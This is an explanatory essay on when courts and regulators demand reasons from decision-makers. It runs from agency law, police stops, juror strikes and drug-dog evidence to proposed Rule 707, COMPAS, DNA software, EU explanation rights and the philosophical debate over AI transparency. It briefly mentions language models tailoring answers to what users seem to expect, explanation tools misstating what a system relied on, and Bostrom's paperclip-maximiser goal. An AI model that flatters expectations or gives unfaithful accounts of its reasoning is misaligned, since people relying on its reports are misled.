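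English public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, as Estates Gazette notes in its report of a housing dispute, though fairness requires them for some kinds of decision. In the High Court case *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993), a college challenged a panel of specialists for giving its research a low rating that would cost the college money. Mr Justice Sedley accepted that having to give reasons can make people decide more carefully and can reveal mistakes. But he excused the panel from giving them, partly because the rating was a matter of academic judgment and partly because reasons written on behalf of a whole group could be artificial. Ten years later, in *Regina (Asha Foundation) v Millenium Commission*, the Court of Appeal held that a committee awarding grants did have to give reasons, but that it only needed to say it had preferred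 other applications.

### American agencies and the Morgan rule

American courts demand more from government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the regulator of the stock market had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The regulator based its order on earlier court decisions about trustees' duties, but the Supreme Court thought those decisions did not support it. The justices held that a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave for it. The regulator then reached the same result, this time citing its own experience of such reorganisations, and in 1947 the justices upheld it.

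The reasons must also make sense. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the road safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because most carmakers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court rejected the decision, largely because the agency had never explained why it did not simply require airbags. It told agencies to show a rational connection between the facts they find and the choice they make.

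However, courts will not normally ask whether these reasons were what moved the official. When Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, set the fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, the agents' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the evidence and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way. Judges do not have to answer questions about how they reach their decisions, and the justices thought officials deserved the same respect. Later decisions allow such questioning only on strong signs of bad faith.

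*Chenery* and *Morgan* show that American courts want an agency to give a justification they can review, not a process explanation. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court accepted the regulator's second set of reasons, although they can hardly have been what first led the agency to block the managers. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows a limit to this acceptance. The government said it wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce voting rights, but internal records showed that the Commerce Secretary had first decided to add the question and then looked for another department to request it. The justices called the stated reason contrived and sent the decision back. They could do so because the officials had left written records, which a person deciding on a hunch would not leave.

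### A police officer's hunch

Police officers have to give reasons even for brief searches. In October 1963 Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective who had patrolled the city centre for 30 years, noticed two men on a street corner. He could not say what first drew his eye to them. He then watched them take turns walking past a shop and looking in the window, about a dozen times in all. Suspecting a robbery, he patted down their coats and found guns.

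In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld Detective McFadden's search because he could describe what he had seen after he first became suspicious. It held that an officer needs "specific and articulable facts", and that courts may give weight to what an experienced officer infers from those facts but must not accept "inarticulate hunches". A detective may therefore use a hunch to decide where to look, much as a radiologist uses a first impression, but he needs facts he can describe before he searches anyone.

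The requirement gives a judge something to compare with other evidence, but officers can learn which facts to report. In New York, they ticked boxes on a form, such as "furtive movements". In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge reviewed records of 4.4 million stops and found that officers had discovered a weapon in only 1.5% of frisks. The stated grounds for a single frisk could look adequate, and only the record of many frisks showed how rarely those grounds led to a weapon.

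The stated reason also does not have to be the real one. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), police may stop a driver who has committed a minor traffic offence even if they want to look for drugs.

### Reasons for removing a juror

Lawyers in American trials can usually remove a certain number of prospective jurors without explanation. When Kentucky tried James Batson, a Black man, for burglary, the prosecutor used this power to remove all four Black candidates. Under *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), a side that suspects discrimination must first point to facts that suggest it. The lawyer who removed the jurors must then give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether the removal was really because of race.

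Here, unlike in *Morgan*, the court needs to know what caused the decision, and it relies largely on the account of the lawyer under suspicion. Lawyers can easily supply a reason. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had removed a man from the jury pool for his long, unkempt hair and his beard. The Supreme Court held that a lawyer's reason need not be persuasive, or even plausible, to reach the judge's final decision. That year, prosecutors in North Carolina received a training handout listing acceptable justifications.

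Some of these reasons may be sincere. The psychologists Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton asked students and practising lawyers to imagine that they were prosecuting a Black defendant and could remove one of two jurors. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other had doubts about statistics. The researchers varied which of the two was Black. Participants removed the journalist about three-quarters of the time when he was Black and about half the time when he was white. They rarely mentioned race, and instead cited the journalist's articles or the other man's doubts. As with choice blindness, a judge who heard only one participant's explanation would have had little evidence of whether race had affected the choice.

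Comparing many decisions reveals more than examining one. Catherine Grosso and Barbara O'Brien examined 173 death penalty cases in North Carolina and found that prosecutors had removed eligible Black jury candidates at about twice the rate of other eligible candidates. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction after a prosecutor had removed 41 of the 42 Black candidates he could have removed over six trials of the same man. Such repeated trials are rare. Since 2018, judges in Washington state have had to refuse a removal if an objective observer could see race as a factor, so they no longer have to decide the lawyer's motive.

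### Drug-detection dogs

A dog cannot give any reason, even a false one. *Florida v. Harris* (2013, reproduced by FindLaw) concerned Aldo, a German shepherd who worked with a Florida police officer, William Wheetley. When Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck over an expired licence plate, Aldo gave his trained signal at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but he did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. When he later stopped Harris again, Aldo gave the same signal, and Wheetley searched and found nothing of interest.

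Florida's highest court ruled that to justify a search based on a drug dog's signal, police must produce the dog's field records, including how often it had signalled when there were no drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because police need only a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime to search a vehicle. A court can presume that the dog's signal justifies a search if a genuine organisation has certified the dog in controlled tests, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested its skill. The defence may then challenge the tests or argue that the handler prompted the dog.

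Justice Kagan thought that a dog's field records could mislead in both directions. If the dog misses drugs in a car, nobody searches the car and nobody learns of the mistake. If it signals at a car with no drugs in it, it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. In a controlled test, the tester knows where the drugs are. Black-box studies rest on the same reasoning, which is right for testing whether a dog can smell drugs. But traces of old drugs can excuse almost any signal when a search finds nothing, and a driver has an interest in whether there are drugs in the car now.

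The share of a dog's signals that are right depends on how many of the cars it sniffs contain drugs, which a controlled test cannot show. If a dog signals at 90% of cars with drugs and 10% of cars without, 90% of its signals will be right when half the cars contain drugs, but only about 32% when one in 20 does. In 2011 the Chicago Tribune reported that 44% of signals by suburban police dogs had led officers to drugs or drug equipment, but only 27% when the driver was Hispanic. The handlers may have been prompting their dogs or using them on Hispanic drivers with less cause for suspicion, and Aldo's certificate could not have revealed either problem.

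### What the handler believes

The tests may also overstate the dog's accuracy. Wheetley reported that Aldo did very well in weekly exercises, but Wheetley had hidden the drugs himself and knew where they were. Harris's lawyers objected to the shortage of blind testing only when the case reached the Supreme Court, which was too late.

*Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) describes an experiment in which 18 certified dog-and-handler teams each searched four rooms of a church twice. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the scent's location in two of the rooms. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives. Two contained hidden sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs, and one of these had red paper at the same spot.

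The handlers reported 225 signals, about one and a half per search, and all of them were wrong. In rooms with red paper, they reported more signals at the paper than anywhere else, and the paper influenced where they reported signals more than the sausage and balls did. The observers recorded only what the handlers called out, so the dogs may have been responding to their handlers, or the handlers may have seen signals that the dogs never gave. The experiment is also weak evidence of error rates on the road, where some cars do contain drugs and nobody puts up a false marker. But it shows that a handler's expectations can lead a certified team to make mistakes, as expectations sometimes do with fingerprint examiners.

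Certificates vary in value too. The UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* notes that no common standard seems to govern the training and testing of drug dogs. *Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) tested working bomb-dog teams against a demanding new standard, which requires 90% correct signals and fewer than 10% false ones. None of the 54 teams scored passed. The best team had 88% correct signals and 6% false ones, and 46 teams found less than 70% of the explosives. Many teams probably had little chance to practise with some of the materials. Teams that did well on the standard tests also tended to do well in more realistic searches, which supports the Supreme Court's faith in controlled testing, provided the tests are hard enough.

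### Two kinds of excuse

Juries and dogs are excused from giving reasons on different grounds. Juries are probably excused because jurors are ordinary citizens who hear one case and go home. They have no policy to pursue and no career to protect, and many people regard their verdict as the community's own. An official who decides thousands of cases has far more power, and a court that reviews her work needs something to review. Nobody has shown that juries are accurate, so a record of accuracy can't be why they are excused. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided some 3,500 criminal cases. The judges agreed with the jury about three-quarters of the time, but nobody knows who was right in the rest. Deciding as a group isn't enough to excuse jurors either, since panels of judges do the same and still publish reasons.

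Aldo had no such standing, and the Supreme Court relied on his training and test results. An opaque AI system can't claim to speak for the community either, so any excuse for not giving reasons must rest on its training and test results, as the dog's did.

The dog is also a closer precedent for AI than the doctor. A doctor who acts on a hunch can offer a justification afterwards, answer a lawyer's questions and pay damages, and other doctors can say whether they would have done the same. With a dog, a court can only examine its record and question the person who relied on it. Dogs and neural networks both learn from examples and feedback, without anyone writing down the rule they follow, and both can fail on cases unlike those they trained on. *Case Study* describes two certified dogs that sniffed a bag containing 13 kg of explosive and gave no signal, perhaps because they had trained only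 on much smaller amounts. Language models, like dogs, also respond to what their user seems to expect, as the experiments with hints showed.

But a drug dog's signal only prompts a search, and the officer usually knows within minutes whether the car contains drugs. If a bank uses an AI system to refuse a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, and the refusal is itself the harm. *Harris* therefore supports using an opaque system to decide where a person should look next, but gives much less support for letting it make the final decision. (Some countries also give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.) A drug dog's task is also narrow, and everyone knows roughly what it is supposed to respond to. A neural network may use any pattern in its data, like the one that made asthma look protective.

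Dogs are also individuals. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs missed more targets when they worked with a second handler, and three would not work for that handler at all. A handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* contrasted dogs with guns, which fire the same whoever holds them. An AI model is more like a gun, since every copy has the same weights. A test of one copy is therefore evidence about all of them under the same conditions, whereas a dog's certificate is not evidence about other dogs. But any fault the test misses will also be in every copy.

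## What do courts and regulators ask of an AI that cannot be explained?

An American judge can presume that a certified drug dog's signal justifies a search. Federal rules are less clear about how a judge should treat an AI system's output when it is offered as evidence at trial. If an expert witness used the system to reach an opinion, Rule 702 requires the judge to decide whether the expert's reliance on it was sound. But a party may also offer the output without an expert. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, and his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Rule 702 does not clearly cover that witness. A party can also submit the output with a certificate of authenticity, but the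 certificate shows only that the machine produced the record, not that the record is correct.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707. Machine-generated evidence would have had to meet Rule 702's conditions if a party offered it without an expert and the same conclusion from a person would have counted as expert testimony. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a blog post by the law firm Proskauer, repeats the committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis.

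The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department opposed. The department also cast the only vote against publication in the supervising Standing Committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Of the 59 written comments submitted by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

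The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* gives the main argument for the proposed rule, that a party should not be able to avoid the safeguards for human experts by using a machine instead. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) shared that aim but thought the text would encourage lawyers to offer unreliable evidence, because it described how to present AI output without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replying that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right about the present rules, but a written procedure might still lead more lawyers to try it.

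Others disliked the link to Rule 702. One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) objected that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms. The committee kept the link because a separate standard for machines seemed worse, since the same output would then face one test if an expert presented it and another if no expert did.

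Many people also thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Roth and a federal public defender, Nicole Owens, used the example of Cellebrite, a company whose tools extract data from phones. A copy of someone's messages may need no expert, but if police use an AI tool to pick out the suspect's key contacts from those messages, the tool is doing an analyst's job. Owens said defenders were already seeing evidence from this kind of AI analysis. The Justice Department replied that the problem had not yet come up in court, that judges could already insist on an expert, and that it would prefer no Rule 707 at all.

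On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Its members agreed unanimously to keep working on a revised draft and to consult technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn.

### What the revised draft would require

The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything machine-generated. The party offering the evidence would have to warn the other side and ordinarily provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The committee had also considered requiring an expert in every case, either only to satisfy the judge or also to face cross-examination at trial. Its members preferred the flexible version, partly because some systems may later become reliable enough to need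 no expert.

Under the accompanying note, if nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. In place of that explanation, the party can have an expert describe the system's training and prove, for example with validation studies, that it makes few errors. (An earlier version, in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), did not mention an expert at this point.)

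The note describes a machine that cannot be explained as one that "has developed the ability to program itself". This describes a neural network poorly, since its developers write the program that trains it. A lawyer who read the wording literally might argue that the warning does not cover an ordinary neural network.

The draft note compares an opaque system with a human expert who relies on experience, and it quotes the 2000 note to Rule 702, which requires such a witness to explain how experience led to the conclusion. The wording of the two notes would give the machine an advantage. Suppose that a perfume tester correctly names 48 of 50 unlabelled strips, that a neural network connected to a chemical sensor gets the same score, and that neither can usefully explain how. The network's owner could cite a sentence in the draft note that lets a low error rate make up for the lack of explanation.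 The 2000 note contains no such sentence, so the tester would have to persuade the judge to read Rule 702 that way.

In practice, the network would probably have a harder time than human experts. Judges have admitted handwriting examiners who seldom learn whether they were right, and police officers who say little about how they decode drug dealers' slang. A party using an opaque system would need data to overcome a presumption against it. The draft note lists criteria that few human experts could satisfy. Under the note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether the opposing side has access to it.

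The committee's main reason for extra caution is that a lawyer can cross-examine a person but not a program. If a judge admitted AI output without an expert, jurors might not hear anyone answer questions about it. The note suggests telling jurors that such evidence can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because it came from a machine.

Neither the draft nor the note defines a low error rate, and a single percentage would not help much. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of different faces. If police use it to compare a security camera image with one suspect's photograph, a false match is very unlikely. If they search 10 million driving licence photographs for a man who is not among them, they should expect about 100 false matches. The judge needs the error rate for the way police used the system in the case. Denbeaux and Risinger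 made the same point about handwriting examiners.

Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* quotes Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member of the committee, on machines whose learning no witness can explain. Sullivan said that the lack of an explanation "doesn't mean it's not reliable", but that courts could not subject such a machine to the traditional *Daubert* analysis. His second claim seems too pessimistic, because two of the four *Daubert* factors, testing and error rates, can be assessed without knowing how a method works inside.

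### Where the project stands, and a rival proposal

The committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, which are realistic fabrications made with AI. Deepfakes raise a different problem from the one Rule 707 addresses, because the judge must decide whether a recording is genuine, not whether a system's conclusion is correct. The committee has a separate working draft for deepfakes, which it has not approved either.

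Rule 707 is still a draft and may never be adopted. Officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI. As of May, no version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The earliest date would be December 2029, since new federal rules normally take effect on 1 December.

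Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, has proposed using the hearsay rule instead. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine whoever made it. The rule covers only statements by people. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives Bellin's example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. The hearsay rule would normally exclude this testimony if the conclusion came from a colleague, but no evidence rule squarely excludes it when the conclusion comes from ChatGPT. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and let the existing exceptions determine which of them a jury may hear.

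This would be a small change to the text, and it would stop the police officer without requiring the judge to assess any software. It also avoids the complaint that Rule 707 encourages people to do without experts, since an expert who could show that an AI tool was reliable could still use it. The hearsay exceptions are harder to apply to AI. Some rest on human psychology, such as the idea that a person who cries out in shock has no time to invent a lie, which doesn't help a judge assess a neural network. Another exception allows hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and a judge who applied it to AI would probably have to look at test results, much as under Rule 707. Bellin's proposal mainly protects the other side's chance to question someone who can answer for the evidence, and does not require a process explanation or a justification.

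### Secret risk scores

State courts had already faced a related problem with software whose owners would not reveal how it worked. Such a program may be simple enough for anyone to understand, but a defendant who can't see it is no better off than if no one could explain it.

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis on suspicion of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from an officer. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from an interview and their criminal record. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated its method of weighing the answers as a trade secret.

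In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of his score without knowing how the company calculated it. Wisconsin's supreme court rejected this, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the score because it came from public records and his own answers. This is a weak reply, because a person can confirm that the program has his correct age and still not know whether it gives age too much weight.

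The court did limit how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it cannot be the determining factor in the sentence. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that no completed study had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about how it classified minority offenders. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself did not understand COMPAS well enough. The court had turned down Northpointe's request to submit a brief.

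*Loomis* thus requires a justification from the judge but no process explanation from the company. The trial judge later said he would have given the same sentence without the score. He may have been right, but Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were just as sure that the position of the stockings had not mattered, and nobody could rerun the hearing without the score to check. The written warnings do not solve this either, because they advise caution with the score without specifying how far to adjust it.

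Data on the score's accuracy would have been more useful. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS on records of about 7,000 defendants in Florida. COMPAS correctly predicted whether they would be arrested again about 65% of the time, and a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was correct 67% of the time. Florida's defendants may differ from Wisconsin's, but the result suggests that Wisconsin's courts could have used a formula that everyone could read and lost little or no accuracy.

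### Access to DNA software

A New Jersey appeals court gave the defence much more in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors had accused Corey Pickett of a fatal shooting, and their evidence included a DNA mixture analysed by a program called TrueAllele. Pickett's lawyers wanted independent experts to examine the program's source code before a judge decided whether to admit the results. The developer offered to let them look at it under strict conditions. Its founder, Mark Perlin, said that reading the roughly 170,000 lines at 10 lines an hour would take eight and a half years, and argued that validation studies were a better way to assess the program.

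This is close to the argument for black-box studies of fingerprint examiners, and it is a good argument but a limited one. The judges thought the defence should not have to take the developer's word for what the tests showed, especially when people connected with the company had taken part in many of the studies. They also cited faults in similar programs. Errors in STRmix's code had affected 60 cases in Queensland, Australia. When a judge ordered New York City's laboratory to disclose its own program's code, a defence expert found that the program left some data out of its calculations without notifying the user. The court ordered the prosecution to give Pickett's experts access to TrueAllele's code and related documents, under a protective order to keep the trade secrets from competitors.

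The STRmix faults are consistent with the strong test results that led a federal appeals court to allow the program. Software can be right in nearly every test and still go wrong on an unusual combination of inputs that nobody tried. Reading the code is one way to find such a combination.

*Pickett* gives a defendant information with which to challenge a program. The prosecution did not have to explain the program in terms that Pickett could follow, and his experts had to find any faults themselves. An order to disclose code would achieve less with a neural network, because the code would mostly describe how to train it and how to multiply numbers. The defence would need the trained weights, or at least permission to run the system on cases it chose. It could then change one feature of an input at a time, as researchers do with language models, and look for errors that the developer's tests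 had missed. The draft of Rule 707 is a step towards such access, since judges would consider whether the other side can obtain a research licence.

### The European right to an explanation

European law gives rights to people affected by automated decisions, whether or not there is a trial. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and those to which the person has explicitly consented. Even in those cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

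A business might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

Scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Article 22 does not mention one, and although the preamble does, a preamble does not create rights by itself. The argument centred on Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

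The Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she could not afford it. She asked the agency how it had reached this result. According to the Austrian court that heard the dispute, the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was good.

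The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The agency might instead tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If it claimed that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see. A national law could not automatically deny access whenever a company claimed a trade secret.

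This is closer to a process explanation than anything in the American rules. Under *Chenery*, a government agency that loses in court may then defend its decision with new reasons. A credit agency that made up a sensible rationale for the refusal would not comply with the European ruling, which requires it to explain the principles it actually applied. The purpose is still practical, because the Court tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest the decision, and the woman could hardly contest the refusal without knowing what had counted against her.

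An opaque system can meet part of this standard. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to assess loan applications and refuses a man who earns 2,000 euros a month. The bank can run the network again with other figures and find that it would have approved him at 2,300. The bank can truthfully tell him this without understanding any of the network's weights. But the network might also have approved him if he had lived in a different postcode, and a bank that mentions only his income leaves out what he would most want to challenge. The ruling's reference to the principles actually applied should forbid this omission, but a customer who sees only one answer can't tell whether there were others.

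### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of decisions made in certain high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can require the organisation that made it to explain clearly the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also covers decisions that a person made with the system's help.

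Article 86 does not require anyone to explain how the system works inside. A company that rejects a job applicant might have to say that software ranked the applications, that a manager interviewed only the top 20, and that the applicant lost marks for lacking a qualification. The company can report the first two facts accurately however opaque the software is, because they describe its own procedure. But if the software is a neural network, the company may not know what lowered the applicant's score, and a manager asked about it later may cite the missing qualification because it sounds reasonable. The article requires clear and meaningful explanations, but it does not repeat the Court of Justice's words about what was actually applied. Courts have yet to settle whether it requires a process explanation or accepts a justification.

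The right to an explanation under Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 27 July an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses that Article 86 covers, those duties now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment appears to leave the date of Article 86 unchanged, since the article belongs to a different chapter of the Act. However, it also postpones the provisions that define a high-risk system, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. Until then, a person refused a loan by an automated system will have to rely on the GDPR, and a job applicant rejected by a manager who took some advice from an AI may have no European right to an explanation.

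## Should AI have to explain itself more than people do?

European law gives people a right to an explanation when a computer refuses them a loan, but neither the GDPR's rules on automated decisions nor Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a bank manager refuses the same loan on a hunch. Philosophers have argued for several years about whether such a double standard is fair.

### The case for a single standard

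Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that AI should not normally have to be more transparent than people. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People cannot fully explain what caused their decisions, and they often make up their reasons afterwards.
2. Opaque AI systems are no worse in this respect, or need not be.
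3. Society accepts decisions from people on these terms, even when the stakes are high.
4. The transparency we demand should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides.
5. So it is unjustified to demand more transparency from AI than from a person making the same decision.

Zerilli and colleagues criticized a position that a House of Lords committee took in 2018. The committee opposed using any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues feared that such rules would keep AI out of the fields where it could help most. They supported a right to an explanation, but not one that required an account of the system's inner workings.

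Their evidence about people included confabulation research and the behaviour of judges. Judges who have already decided what outcome is fair may search earlier cases until they find a justification. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of which witness was honest. Even when a judge lists the factors behind a sentence and the weight given to each, nobody can see how the judge chose those weights.

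One argument for holding AI to a stricter standard than people is that a single algorithm may decide millions of cases. Zerilli and colleagues replied that a supreme court's rulings also bind millions of people, and that higher stakes call for more transparency from any decision-maker. But supreme courts publish detailed reasons. By the same principle, a credit-scoring system that every bank in a country uses should meet a stricter standard than a single loan officer.

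### Why people feel that they understand a judge

Zerilli and colleagues suspected that people demand more of AI because they overestimate how transparent other people are. Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues tested a similar idea in experiments published in 2022, which Emma Young describes in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (2022). Online participants read about one of three tasks: estimating whether a defendant would reoffend, looking for disease in an MRI scan, or choosing whom to hire from a video interview. Some read that a human expert would decide, and others that an algorithm would. In all three cases, people who read about the expert said they understood the process better.

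Other participants had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would reach the decision before they rated their understanding. Trying to explain something tends to make people more realistic about how well they understand it. These participants gave lower ratings for both, but the drop was larger for the human expert, and in some cases the gap between the two disappeared.

Two further experiments suggested a cause. When the researchers told people that even non-experts could easily judge the risk of reoffending, people felt they understood the expert better, but not the algorithm. Thinking about how they differed from a radiologist made people feel they understood the radiologist less well, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect. Bonezzi and colleagues concluded that people assume an expert thinks much as they do.

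These experiments measured only how well people felt they understood, so they don't show that experts and algorithms are equally hard to understand. Nor did the gap disappear in every case. But if the feeling of understanding is largely an illusion, it is a poor reason to excuse human experts from explaining themselves. That could mean requiring less explanation from AI or more from people. Bonezzi and colleagues would require less from AI where it is more accurate, but Emma Young points out that somebody first has to show that it is more accurate.

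*Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) suggests that demanding transparency from AI can make the whole justice system more transparent. For example, if a judge knows that a bail program considers only previous convictions and missed court dates, the lawyers can bring up what it left out. Judges also need to know what the program's output means, because mock jurors who heard that someone was "high risk" greatly overestimated the risk. Courts could make magistrates' decisions more transparent too, by publishing each magistrate's decisions with the facts of the cases.

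### Explaining AI by beliefs and goals

Zerilli and colleagues wanted AI systems to give the kind of reasons people give. They borrowed an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said we can explain behaviour by physics, by design, or by treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. He called the last the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, not which of her neurons fired.

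For a system that sets the price of car insurance, Zerilli and colleagues give four examples of explanations at roughly this level:

- how much each factor, such as driving at night, raised or lowered the estimated risk of an accident;
- what share of drivers of the same age or sex got the cheapest price;
- what happened to a similar customer in the past;
- what would have changed the result, such as doing no more than 10% of one's driving at night.

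Software can produce explanations like these without anyone understanding the network. A tool called LIME makes small changes to the facts of a case, records how the system's answers change, and fits a simple formula that approximates the system's answers for similar cases. Cynthia Rudin, who advocates simple models, objects that such a formula cannot be completely faithful to the original system, because if it were, nobody would need that system.

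The difference can matter a lot to the person affected. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, imagines a system that predicts which prisoners will reoffend. If age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the software that explains the predictions may cite a prisoner's age when the system relied on ethnicity. Zerilli has suggested requiring that AI explanations predict a system's decisions at least as well as people's reasons predict their decisions. The false explanation about age might pass that test, because it would often predict the system's decision correctly. In a later paper, Zerilli accepted that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are not always enough.

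### Two situations that call for more

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that AI should meet a higher standard in at least two kinds of situation. One is when people need to know how a system's design produced a decision. In 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed, killing 189 people. The plane's stabilising software relied on a single sensor, which wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so the software pushed the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it would not tell an engineer that the design needed a second sensor.

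Design can explain human behaviour too. If a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, we attribute the swearing to the disorder, not to a wish to offend. But scientists seldom know enough about the brain to explain a decision this way, whereas engineers can inspect an algorithm and change it. Zerilli and colleagues agree that there is reason to make important decisions as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI must therefore be more transparent than people, because it can be. This is arguably still a single standard, which AI is better able to meet.

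The Boeing software was ordinary code that engineers could read, so the example does not show that they could explain a neural network the same way. The example is also a stronger argument for giving the design to investigators than for giving it to passengers.

In Günther and Kasirzadeh's other situation, a system works properly but nobody can describe what it does in terms of beliefs and goals. They imagine a network that detects dogs in 1,200-pixel pictures. Its decision may depend on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's and multiplied by a third pixel's. It may be true that the network would have detected a dog if one pixel had been blue, but this isn't a reason in any ordinary sense, and it may not help anyone predict the network's output for the next picture.

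They say that in such cases we have no choice but to explain the system by its design. The example shows that Zerilli and colleagues' proposal will sometimes fail, but not that a design explanation would help, since someone could know every step of that calculation and still not know whether to trust the result. A test on thousands of new pictures would be more useful.

### Familiar and unfamiliar mistakes

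In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* (2024), Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people. He denies that this makes AI equally acceptable, because what remains hidden may be different in each. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has warned that a powerful AI system might turn the universe into paper clips in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. We can be sure that no person will decide to do that, however little we know about how people decide.

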